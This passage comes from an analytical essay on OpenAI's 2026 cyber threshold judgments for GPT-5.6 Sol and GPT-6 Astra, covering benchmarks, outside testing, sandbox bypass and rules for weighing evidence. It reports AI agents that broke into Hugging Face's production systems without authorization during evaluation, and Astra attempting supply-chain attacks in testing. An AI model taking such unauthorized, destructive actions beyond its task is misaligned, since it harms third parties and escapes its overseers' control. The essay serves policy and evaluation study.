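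The effort setting made a large difference too. Pedhapati ran Sol at two settings, Medium and Ultra. He stopped Medium after about 430 million tokens because it kept retrying approaches that had failed and couldn't read and write freely outside the heap sandbox. Ultra, which divided the work among 74 sub-agents, used 2.1 billion tokens and finished. A tester who had tried only Medium might have concluded that Sol couldn't do the task.

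OpenAI's cyber section doesn't specify whether VulnLMP used Ultra or something similar. If it used neither, the rule-out would be weaker. But one successful run can't show how often Ultra would succeed, and Pedhapati's claim that exploit development is "dead" goes well beyond that result.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most public challenge to OpenAI's rating of Sol as below Critical came from an attack that nobody had planned as a test. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym looked for solutions to their tasks by breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement on July 21, twelve days after publishing the system card that gave this rating.

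Nolan (2026) reported the criticism four days later in the Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* Tyler Johnston (printed as "Johnson" in the article), founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" of the framework would make the models Critical. He pointed out that they had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack didn't cross the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how that threshold works. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical designation and whether it would have safeguards that meet the Critical standard before going further.

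OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

At the time, the public knew only that the attack involved Sol and a more capable unreleased model. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the activity to an internal research model about the size of Sol. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also stressed that this model was mainly responsible, and Axios had earlier distinguished the model from Astra.

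Sol's confirmed part was much smaller. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described one Sol agent that reproduced an exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, then tried and failed to reach more of the system. Other Sol agents read or copied small amounts of protected data using credentials that had already leaked or that agents had taken from Hugging Face. This shows that Sol could make use of an attack in progress, but it isn't evidence that Sol could have found the zero-days and carried out the main attack alone. The incident is therefore only weak evidence against the July rule-out for Sol.

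OpenAI had published no capability level for the research model, so there was no public conclusion about it to refute. But OpenAI applies the Critical threshold to unreleased models too, so Calvin's question about an "internally deployed model" was still a good one after the August reports.

Whether Hugging Face's systems count as hardened is disputable. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". That sentence comes from a section on lessons for security teams, not from a threshold judgment, but it would be odd for OpenAI to call the systems hardened there and then deny that they are hardened under the framework.

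One could object that a production system isn't necessarily well defended. The agents found working credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and the flaw that let them run code on Hugging Face's servers didn't require corrupting memory, so mitigations such as ASLR and canaries wouldn't have stopped them from exploiting it. But the agents ran code on 41 servers, and in under 13 hours they went from running code in one isolated part of the system to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. Real companies do leave credentials exposed, and an attacker who can use them doesn't need to break the stronger defenses.

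Johnston himself raised a doubt about the exploit part of Critical. He thought the phrase "of all severity levels" might require the model to show something more severe, such as an exploit that takes control of an operating system's kernel. Agents did gain root access, the highest ordinary level of control, on at least one Hugging Face machine, but that isn't the same as a kernel exploit. It's also unclear whether a few zero-days in one company's software count as exploits in "many" critical systems.

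The strategy part of Critical fits the attack better because it has no requirement about severity or the number of systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they devised the route themselves. The definition also requires the strategy to be "novel", and whether this one was depends on how the word is read. Stolen credentials and flaws in how uploaded files are processed are familiar, but OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization.

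The agents also shared discoveries, which OpenAI thought had made them much more capable than one agent working alone. That may explain why tests of separate agents gave less warning. The sharing isn't a strong reason to discount the result, since a human attacker could also run many copies of a model and let them communicate.

No outside investigator publicly settled what level the model had reached. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its findings about the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, wrote an independent report, but OpenAI described its subject as alignment, meaning whether the models acted as their developers intended.

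Johnston also criticized OpenAI over the safeguards required at High. In February, OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't require some safeguards against misaligned behavior because the model hadn't shown that it could work independently for long periods. Johnston argued that the models in the July attack clearly could work that way, and asked where those safeguards were. This criticism holds even if neither model was Critical.

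By July 25, the day Fortune published the criticism, OpenAI had stopped all training and inference related to the research model. A Critical rating would also have required a halt, but OpenAI presented the stop as part of its response to the incident. Its August blog post didn't give the model a capability level.

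## GPT-6 Astra: Critical for OpenAI, with limits reported by Irregular

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability for an upcoming model, Astra. On September 1, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, OpenAI's first such finding, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, which had also worked with OpenAI to test Astra, found that the model was a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but did not successfully attack a "fully hardened" target.

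### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI gave very little evidence in its August announcement. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days, along with expert assessments, but named no test and gave no score. It wrote that it had reached its conclusion the night before.

By September, OpenAI had run further evaluations and described some of them. It reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a strong result on a new set of recent V8 flaws, and two attacks on protected software. In one attack, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file. In the other, it went from an ordinary user account to root on a hardened operating system. OpenAI didn't date these results, so some of them may already have informed the August announcement. The evidence made public between the two statements doesn't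 show which result changed OpenAI's mind.

The second step changed the label more than the precautions, because OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and had begun monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It had similarly applied safeguards for the High level to GPT-5.3-Codex before it was sure they were necessary.

### What the experts did

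According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts supervised the two attacks for safety and validated the results, but OpenAI barred them from giving Astra any expert knowledge or ideas, or influencing the direction of its research. OpenAI's term for the attacks, "expert-led assessments", suggests more guidance than the experts gave. In most research of this kind, a person picks the part of the program to attack and stops the agent from following dead ends.

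Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex tool at the Ultra effort setting, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. It started with an objective, the target's source code and builds, and common tools such as debuggers.

Astra first broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build lacked some of the production version's mitigations. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

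Astra attacked a weakened version of a program and then the protected one, and OpenAI reported how long each stage took. The second stage took 12 of the 41 hours, or 29 percent. OpenAI hasn't named the mitigations missing from the weakened version, so we can't assume that those 12 hours cover bypassing all of the browser's protections. The process sandbox probably wasn't among the missing mitigations, since OpenAI describes the chain as achieving "unsandboxed code execution", which implies that there was a sandbox to escape. If so, Astra escaped the sandbox during the first 29 hours and spent the other 12 on lesser protections.

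The September 1 announcement didn't mention the weakened build. If the experts hadn't checked it, OpenAI might have reported the first success as an attack on a hardened browser, even though its own staff had set up the test.

Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened configuration of the operating system and had a working exploit within 12 hours. According to OpenAI's announcement, Astra chained multiple vulnerabilities together, but according to the system card, it found several and used one to finish the exploit. The system card is more detailed and probably more accurate, but its account is weaker evidence that Astra can combine kernel vulnerabilities. The attack was also local, so the attacker must already be running code on the machine.

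OpenAI disclosed the flaws to the maintainers. It withheld the product names, configurations and methods because some systems may still be vulnerable. That is a good reason, but without those details outsiders cannot check how hardened the targets were.

### Astra and the words of the threshold

The evidence fits "without human intervention" best. A person did notice the problem with the browser build and tell Astra to continue, but that corrected the testers' mistake, and an attacker would have started with the official release. Starting on an easier build may still have helped Astra, as staged goals may have helped Sol in Pedhapati's Chrome experiment, so the 41 hours may underestimate how long a direct attack on the official release would take.

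"All severity levels" is harder to check because OpenAI published no severity ratings for the exploits. A web page that runs commands outside the sandbox is about as serious as a browser attack gets, so Astra has very likely produced exploits of the highest severity. A model that can do this can probably also develop exploits of low and moderate severity, which a strict reading of the phrase would require.

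The weakest fit is with "many hardened real-world critical systems". The system card describes one browser and one kernel. (In the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, these become hardened "browsers" and "operating-systems", in the plural.) OpenAI ran "several" such evaluations but didn't report how many targets Astra failed to break. That number matters. Let $p$ be Astra's chance of success on a hardened target. If OpenAI tried only two, treated here as independent and equally hard, the lowest rate compatible with two successes, at a one-sided confidence level of 95 percent, is given by

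$$p^2 = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.22.$$

With two successes on five targets, the lower limit would be about 8 percent.

"Many" may still be justified, because browsers and kernels are among the best-defended programs in common use. A model that breaks one of each in under two days apiece can probably break a good number of less scrutinized systems. The other results below give this reasonable extrapolation some support, but it is still an extrapolation, and OpenAI hasn't specified how many systems "many" requires.

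OpenAI also didn't specify which of the two conditions for Critical Astra met. Its plain-language explanation describes finding unknown flaws and exploiting them across many well-protected systems, which matches the exploit condition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, instead says that Astra can develop "new ways" to exploit such flaws. The word "new" resembles "novel" in the strategy condition, and the exploit condition doesn't require new methods. Neither expert-led attack tests the strategy condition very directly, because OpenAI chose the program to attack and gave Astra the source code.

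### How much the benchmarks counted

Astra did better than Sol on every exploit benchmark that OpenAI reported. The first two rows come from the launch announcement, and the third draws on both the announcement and the system card.

| Test | What the model attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known V8 flaws, engine protections on | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in applications, V8 and the Linux kernel | 30.3% | 42.4% |
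| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 20 recent V8 flaws | 5.5% or 11.5% | 31.5% or 39.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets, nearly all with unknown flaws | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

The perfect score means Astra achieved code execution at least once in five attempts on each of the 41 flaws, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that prior exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the score. When Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw in one task, it recalled and used a different published flaw in V8. A real attacker might do the same against outdated software, but such a success is weak evidence of skill with unknown flaws.

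OpenAI therefore built the newer set from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's success rate on these was between 30 and 40 percent. The drop from 100 percent doesn't cleanly measure how much memory helped, because ExploitBench counts the best of five attempts and gives partial credit, and some of the newer flaws may not allow code execution at all. Astra also found two previously unknown V8 flaws and used them in its exploits.

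(OpenAI published both figures for Astra without explaining the difference. For Sol, OpenAI blamed the 5.5 percent on a limit of 300 turns and gave 11.5 percent for runs that hit fewer limits. Even the least flattering comparison, 31.5 with 11.5, has Astra succeeding almost three times as often.)

The ExploitGym score has an ambiguity that matters more here. Wang and colleagues turned off all the switchable protections for their headline results, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it did the same. If it did, 42.4 percent is a success rate on weakened targets and should be discounted before anyone compares it with the Critical definition.

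OpenAI had classed ExploitBench and ExploitGym as merely informational for Sol in July. It wrote that its Astra evaluation combined public and private benchmarks with expert assessments, so it gave the benchmarks at least some weight, but it set no Critical score for any of them. The Critical judgment would probably stand without them, because the expert-led tests required a model to go from an unknown flaw to control of a complete, protected browser or operating system, which none of the benchmarks requires.

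The benchmarks mattered more on September 22, when OpenAI judged two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to be below Critical. It relied on automated tests and reported no expert-led attack by either model. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7 percent on ExploitBench, slightly above its predecessor, but only 5.5 percent on the recent flaws, and it broke one of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench. Poor results on tests easier than the threshold are decent evidence that a model is below it. But OpenAI had just attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's identical 5.5 percent to the turn limit, and it doesn't say whether the limit also lowered GPT-6 Sol's score.

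OpenAI also retired VulnLMP, the test on which it had based the rule-outs for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and published no VulnLMP result for Astra. It missed an opportunity, because running Astra, the first model it considered Critical, through VulnLMP would have shown whether the test can detect such a model. OpenAI also did not report giving GPT-5.6 Sol the 41 hours and 64 sub-agents that Astra had. We can't tell how much of the difference between "no full chain" in July and a full chain in September came from the model rather than the test.

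### Irregular's results for Astra

In FrontierCyber, Irregular's benchmark of real products, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the rates by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

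Sol solved only 6 percent of the Hard challenges in Irregular's earlier report. Its higher rates here don't mean it improved. Irregular updates the benchmark as products change and warns against comparing runs from different versions or dates, partly because unknown flaws become public over time. The two columns above come from the same version.

Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. With so few challenges, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 35 percent, by the same calculation as for Sol. But it is a little more informative than Sol's zero. If Astra were as good on Elite challenges as on Hard ones, and the seven were independent, it would fail all of them only about 3 percent of the time, so something about the Elite targets probably does stop it.

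Irregular describes how Astra used a memory flaw in a widely deployed database, including its latest release, to run code on the server. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way for an app that only had permission to read text messages to change or delete them. In longer simulated operations, its average success rate was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for Sol.

Astra also exploited a previously unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox for that challenge. Irregular stated that a complete attack would need a separate sandbox escape. OpenAI's system card lists browsers among the products that Astra attacked successfully in Irregular's tests, but doesn't mention that the sandbox was disabled. Irregular doesn't report how many of the other 85 solved challenges ran with a defense missing, so the total of 86 is an upper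 limit on Astra's successes against products with all their normal protections.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI repeated this finding in the system card right after describing successes in its own tests against a hardened browser and kernel, without reconciling the two. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding rightly warned against conflating the two evaluations, but that warning doesn't explain why their results differ.

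### Why the two findings differ

Part of the answer is that the targets were different. In the one browser challenge Irregular described, the sandbox was off, so Astra had no chance to demonstrate the escape that OpenAI reported. The goals may also have been harder. Some FrontierCyber challenges start with only an incoming text message and require gaining control of a phone and keeping it after a reboot, whereas OpenAI's kernel attack started with code already running on the machine. OpenAI also supplied source code, while in Irregular's text message case Astra had to reverse-engineer parts of the phone's software. This doesn't prove that the Elite challenges were harder than OpenAI's browser target, because Irregular hasn't published what those challenges were.

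Elicitation may also have contributed to Irregular's zero. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI's tests gave it access to the web. Irregular's report doesn't state the effort setting, time limit or number of sub-agents. Astra spent 41 hours on the browser, and allowing that long for each of Irregular's 226 challenges would take more than 9,000 hours of run time, so Irregular may well have allowed much less. If so, the shorter run time would partly explain the zero. An effect this large is plausible, since Sol succeeded at the Ultra setting and failed at Medium in Pedhapati's experiment, but nobody can test this explanation without knowing Irregular's settings.

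The best-supported explanation is that the two organizations use "hardened" differently. OpenAI applied it to an official browser release and to an operating system in a hardened configuration. Irregular must mean something stricter, as it did in its report on Sol, because one of Astra's successes was against an up-to-date phone. Irregular also changed its wording from "clear limitations against hardened targets" for Sol by adding the word "fully" for Astra.

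On this reading, the two findings are compatible. The Critical definition requires success against hardened targets but doesn't require those targets to be fully hardened, so a model could meet it while failing against the best-defended products. Irregular's finding still counts against a broad reading of "many", because it suggests that Astra couldn't break a class of important systems with the effort Irregular allowed. A direct test would be to run Astra on the Elite challenges with OpenAI's setup, or to have Irregular attack the official browser release with its sandbox on.

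The outside tests of Astra that Gooding describes, other than Irregular's, do little to settle the disagreement because they examined whether the model stays within its instructions, deceives people or is misled by malicious text. AISI tested Astra on supply-chain attacks in simulations, where other AI models produced the responses to everything it did. Such simulations can show what Astra will try, but not whether an attack would get past real defenses.

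After testing Mythos Preview, AISI predicted that environments without defenses would no longer distinguish between the most capable models, and it planned to simulate networks with active monitoring and incident response. But in a later comparison of the leading models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, AISI wrote that its networks still had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

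### Disclosures in October and November

The system card's change log runs to September 29 and lists no revision of the cyber judgment. The later disclosures made the judgment more plausible, though none was an independent replication of the September attacks.

In October, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run code on affected systems. OpenAI had found it while testing its own defenses by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, and hadn't released a new version. Whether the flaw was a zero-day depends on whether the term requires maintainers to be unaware of the bug itself or only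 of the danger it poses.

Later that month, two critical flaws were reported in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* credits human researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol, so the case doesn't replicate Astra's results. It is better evidence of the abilities of Sol, which OpenAI considers below Critical. PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying bug since 2024 without finding a way to exploit it, and people working with AI found one within two weeks.

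The strongest follow-up evidence comes from GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra security training that OpenAI also classifies as Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), agents using it and other OpenAI models escaped from isolated virtual machines and ran code on the host computers. This adds another kind of protected system to the browser and the kernel, although one of the models used was more specialized than Astra. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. These vulnerabilities are all in one system, and the article doesn't specify how many were previously unknown or which kernel protections were on.

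Tests by Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, also gave some support for the strategy limb. Dragos tested OpenAI models in a controlled lab. Its chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, said that one model was told "almost nothing" and found two zero-days in engineering software by itself while on a mock power plant network. He didn't name the model or describe the network's defenses.

GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, said the browser had entered 2026 as one of the world's "most hardened and scrutinized codebases". He meant that people and earlier AI models had already searched and repaired the code, which is a different kind of hardening from a sandbox or address randomization. The 81 findings are good evidence that the model can discover flaws in such code, but Help Net Security doesn't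 report that the model exploited any of them.

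## Three rules for untested bypass and where they disagree

OpenAI judged Astra Critical after it broke out of a protected browser. It had judged GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical after Sol failed to complete that kind of attack. Both judgments follow a demonstration rule, under which a model crosses a threshold only when testers see its exploit work on a protected system. Developers also used two other rules in 2026. Under a partial-credit rule, they count exploit primitives and successes on weakened targets as progress toward the threshold. Under a precautionary rule, they treat a bypass that nobody has tested properly as an open question and apply the higher level's safeguards in the meantime.

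(These names aren't the companies' own. OpenAI used all three rules within about seven months, sometimes on the same model.)

### Waiting for a working exploit

The demonstration rule follows the wording of the Critical threshold, which requires "functional" exploits in "hardened" systems. An exploit that stops at the sandbox meets neither condition. The rule also guards against inflated claims, because anyone who asks whether the attack worked on the released product will quickly discount Feedbagel's headline about browser sandbox exploits and Pedhapati's "full Chrome exploit." Applying the rule also improved OpenAI's own evidence, because it led Astra to go back and attack the browser's official release.

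The rule defines what would prove that a model has crossed the threshold, but a lack of that proof doesn't rule out a crossing. A developer that tests two targets for a day and one that tests fifty targets for a month can both report that their model produced no full-chain exploit. OpenAI's framework lets its Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model lacks a capability if its scores on automated tests stay below preset levels, and the framework sets no minimum number of targets or runs for these determinations. This gives companies an incentive to search less, because doing so makes them more likely to keep the lower label.

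A third verdict, "undetermined," would fix much of this. A developer could report it after a small failed search without lowering the standard for concluding that a model has crossed the threshold. To rule out a crossing, the developer would then need a search large enough that a model above the threshold would probably have succeeded.

### Counting the parts of an attack

Two benchmarks in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 score partial progress differently. The ExploitBench score is the average share of 16 graded abilities that a model demonstrates on each flaw, while ExploitGym gives no credit for a primitive that never leads to code execution. A model that always demonstrated eight of the 16 abilities and then stalled would score 50 percent on ExploitBench, but zero on ExploitGym if it stalled at the same stage there.

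The case for partial credit is that attackers don't need one tool to do everything. Ben Asher and colleagues made this point about the first Firefox exploits, which were useless against the full browser but could serve as one part of a chain. Partial credit also gives earlier warning. In VulnLMP, neither GPT-5.5 nor Sol completed a full chain, but Sol's primitives showed progress.

The main problem is that an average can hide whether the parts add up to an attack. A model could score about 50 percent on ExploitBench by demonstrating all 16 abilities on half of the flaws and none on the rest. It would be far more dangerous than a model that got the same score by stalling halfway on every flaw. Partial successes can also all lack the same piece. None of Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits included a sandbox escape, so another hundred like them would not bring a full attack any closer.

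Partial credit also fits some thresholds badly. The exploit part of the Critical threshold excludes human intervention, so a step that a person might supply can't count toward it. Partial credit fits thresholds about helping human attackers much better.

### Acting before the evidence is in

OpenAI's framework supports the demonstration rule for the label but the precautionary rule for safeguards. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination. It also requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical.

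OpenAI cited a precedent when it announced in August that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. In June 2025, it had strengthened safeguards and expanded testing as its models approached the High threshold in biology. With Astra, the precaution came 25 days before OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold. If the company had waited for that conclusion, Astra might have spent those weeks in less isolated environments with less monitoring. (Some of the tightening would probably have happened anyway because of the attack on Hugging Face.)

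One objection to this rule is that it has no stopping point. No finite test proves that a model lacks a capability, so a developer can always say that it "cannot rule out" the next level. The rule needs a trigger, such as a specified score or kind of primitive in a hardened program. OpenAI used three canary tests as the trigger for GPT-5.3-Codex but named no trigger for Astra in August.

The rule can also make the label ambiguous. Altman said that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, while OpenAI was only "treating" it as High. Five months later, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" Sol as High, as it had done for GPT-5.3-Codex, but in the next sentence it wrote that the smaller Terra and Luna "do reach our High threshold." Sol is more capable than either of them, so it must reach High too. OpenAI therefore used "treating" both for a model that might reach High and for one that did.

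A company can easily avoid this by publishing its judgment of the capability and its choice of safeguards as two separate statements, such as "capability undetermined" and "High safeguards applied."

### What developers agree on

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its technical report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) draws on discussions among experts at these companies, so it is a good record of what developers accept, though not an independent one.

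The companies largely agree on two kinds of threshold, one for models that significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one for models that can carry out a complete attack without human intervention. The companies also agree that one test result will rarely show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers should weigh several sources of evidence together. The Frontier Model Forum adds that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

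They agree much less about protected targets. The table summarizes the thresholds that the Forum collected. It shows the top level for Microsoft and OpenAI, and the two levels about intrusion for Meta.

| Company | Who carries out the attack | Protections on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | a moderately skilled person with the model's help | none mentioned |
| Anthropic | a person with the model's help, or the model | none mentioned |
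| Google DeepMind | a person with the model's help | none mentioned |
| Meta | the model, automatically | full patching and multi-factor login, or software that follows "security-best practices" |
| Microsoft | a low-skilled person, or an expert with ample resources | "hardened targets," but only for the expert |
| OpenAI | the model | "hardened" systems or targets |

(Anthropic's entry comes from an earlier version of its policy and was never a formal threshold.)

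Meta comes closest to a testable definition, because a tester can check whether a network is fully patched and requires a second login factor. The Frontier Model Forum found "limited consensus" on what counts as a security best practice and suggested that developers agree on a standard. Until they do, OpenAI and Irregular can both be right even if they disagree about whether Astra beat a hardened target.

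The Forum also lists five tasks that make it harder to mount an attack, and recommends testing whether a model does them much better than existing tools:

- planning an attack;
- discovering a new zero-day exploit;
- developing complex malware;
- gaining further privileges or moving through a system;
- attacking a hardened target autonomously.

On this list, defeating a mitigation is part of the last task, and sometimes of the second, rather than a separate task. A developer could therefore test all five and still not report whether its model failed at the bypass or long before it. The Forum wants developers to consider the five together, which is close to the partial-credit rule, but it gives no advice on how to weigh a success that didn't include a bypass.

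### Bypass as a separate bottleneck

How much a success on a target without mitigations should count depends partly on whether models get better at bypassing mitigations as their other skills improve. If they do, a high score on weakened targets is an early sign of success on protected ones. If bypass is a separate skill, a model could score highly on weakened targets for years without crossing the capability threshold.

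ExploitGym supports the idea of general improvement, since the models that did best without protections also kept the largest share of their exploits with protections on. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is a counterexample, because it never escaped V8's heap sandbox.

For the browser's process sandbox, the distinction may be less sharp than it looks. An escape usually takes a second flaw, so the attacker has to find and exploit something twice. Suppose a model succeeds at each half with chance $s$, and the two halves are independent and equally hard. Its chance of completing the chain is then

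$$P(\text{chain}) = s^2.$$

A model with $s = 10\%$ completes 1 percent of chains, so a small test would almost certainly show zero completions. If a later model reaches $s = 50\%$, it completes 25 percent, even though it has gained no new skill.

This very simple model leaves out the work of making the two exploits fit together, but it suggests an easy precaution. A developer can measure the halves separately and watch for both to rise, because that is when a count of zero full chains is least reassuring. The model is also consistent with OpenAI's diagnosis that Sol had poor judgment about which leads to pursue, since better judgment would help with both halves at once.

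Bypassing canaries and address randomization may depend on general skill too. The evidence on sandboxes is thinner.

### Who else could supply the bypass

An attacker who lacks a bypass can sometimes get one elsewhere. Let $h$ be the chance that another source supplies it when the model can't. The product rule then becomes

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(S) \times [\,b + (1-b)h\,],$$

where $P(S)$ is the model's success rate without protections and $b$ is its own bypass rate. Take a model with $P(S) = 60\%$ and $b = 5\%$. Alone, it completes 3 percent of attacks. If outside help is available half the time, the figure is about 32 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the helper.

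Much of the dispute between the demonstration and partial-credit rules is about $h$. It is zero by definition for a threshold that requires autonomy, but it could be large for a threshold about assisted misuse. When $h$ is large, the score on the weakened target matters more than the model's own skill at bypass.

Some attackers do have access to bypasses. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy brief from a think tank, notes that people who find critical flaws can often earn more by selling them to brokers, criminals or governments than by reporting them. Attackers may not even need a secret flaw. In a survey of organizations that run industrial equipment, cited in the brief, only 15 percent applied patches monthly or more often. Against a system that is months out of date, a published sandbox escape may be enough. (Such a system isn't hardened in any useful sense, so this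 bears on real harm more than on the Critical threshold.)

One argument for the demonstration rule is that the people most likely to already have a sandbox escape are skilled or well funded, while most companies' thresholds concern help for people with little skill. A novice who gets a browser exploit without an escape may not know what is missing. The Frontier Model Forum observes that frameworks generally set no thresholds for the most capable attackers, even though those attackers could do the most harm. Microsoft's top level is a partial exception because it covers help for a well-resourced expert, so partial credit for an incomplete exploit makes the most sense there.

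### How long the gap lasts

Even when a rule-out is correct, the situation it describes may not last long. Opus 4.6 could barely exploit Firefox's JavaScript shell in February, and two months later Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had taken part in a full browser escape. OpenAI published its rule-out for Sol on July 9, announced its doubts about Astra 29 days later, and declared Astra Critical 25 days after that.

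Rivals take longer to catch up. IAPS projected that Chinese models could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner, citing an estimate that they trail American models by about seven months. The seven-month estimate is for general capability, so the lag in exploit development could be shorter or longer.

A rule-out also becomes less reliable as people build better tools around the model. For this reason, IAPS treats test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. It reports that AISI improved performance on simulated attacks by up to 59 percent by raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, and that small models from late 2024 completed some simulated networks when researchers gave them extra tools and software to coordinate their work. OpenAI commits to reassessing its evaluations as such techniques improve, which should include revisiting old rule-outs.

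A short gap strengthens the case for precaution. If a company will probably need Critical safeguards within a few months, building them early wastes relatively little even if the current model turns out to be below the threshold, because the next model can use them. But a short gap does not justify calling the current model Critical.

### Which mistake costs more

A developer can miss a crossing or raise a false alarm. Let $C_m$ be the cost of a missed crossing, $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm, and $p$ the probability that the model is above the threshold. Applying the stronger safeguards is the better bet when

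$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a missed crossing is 20 times as costly, the developer should act at any probability above about 5 percent.

Missing a threshold crossing could lead to severe harm. At Critical, OpenAI's framework describes the danger as one actor causing catastrophe by attacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. Even at High, it warns that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. A company that misses such a crossing may therefore make its later tests less reliable too.

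False alarms have downsides too. OpenAI wrote that higher security standards for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays," although part of that followed the Hugging Face attack. It also warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defensive security work. In July, OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but expected that advantage to shrink as offensive skills improved. Defenders may therefore have only a limited time to use the advantage, which makes the harm from delaying their work easy to underrate.

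Under the formula, a failed search is stronger evidence when it covers more targets. Suppose a developer starts with a 20 percent probability that its model is Critical, and assumes that a Critical model has a 30 percent chance of breaking each target and that a model below Critical never succeeds. If the model fails on two independent targets, the probability that it is Critical falls only to about 11 percent, which is still above the 5 percent cutoff. If it fails on ten, the probability falls to 0.7 percent. A report of "no full-chain exploit" would therefore justify precaution after two targets but ordinary safeguards after ten.

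People can disagree about the 20 percent and the cost ratio. But the number of targets is a fact that the developer already has.

### What a threshold claim should state

Most disputes over the 2026 judgments depended on a few missing facts. A developer making a threshold claim should state which protections were on and which were off, whether the model tried to bypass them, how many targets and runs the test included, what help people gave the model, and what evidence would reverse the claim. The table applies this list to two of OpenAI's judgments.

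| What to state | GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical | Astra, Critical (browser attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Protections present | "standard configurations," not defined | official stable release, with a sandbox |
| Bypass attempted | not reported for each protection | yes, and it succeeded |
| Targets and runs | number not published | one success in 41 hours, failures on other targets not published |
| Human help | campaigns "supervised and redirected," by whom not specified | experts barred from giving ideas |
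| Evidence that would reverse it | implied: a full chain or another "Critical-level outcome" | not specified |

The claim should distinguish a bypass that the model never attempted from one that it attempted and failed. The Firefox test had no process sandbox, so it doesn't show whether Mythos Preview could escape one. If a model spends a week trying to escape a real sandbox and fails, that is evidence about its ability to bypass it. The claim should also state the time and computing used, since Sol completed Pedhapati's Chrome task at one effort setting after OpenAI's cheaper setting had failed.

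Reports should describe what kind of help humans gave, not just whether they gave any. Choosing the target, supplying source code, suggesting a promising part of the program and rejecting a dead end replace different skills. OpenAI's account of Astra described the help much better than Pedhapati's mention of "limited nudges."

The most useful item may be what would change the developer's mind, which developers rarely specify. For Sol, OpenAI could have written that one autonomous sandbox escape on an official browser release would reverse the rule-out, and specified whether a remote attack on a major database would count. Readers could then have compared GPT-5.6-Cyber's findings a month later with a standard set in advance. For Astra, repeated failures on a larger set of hardened systems would undermine the claim that it can break into "many" of them.

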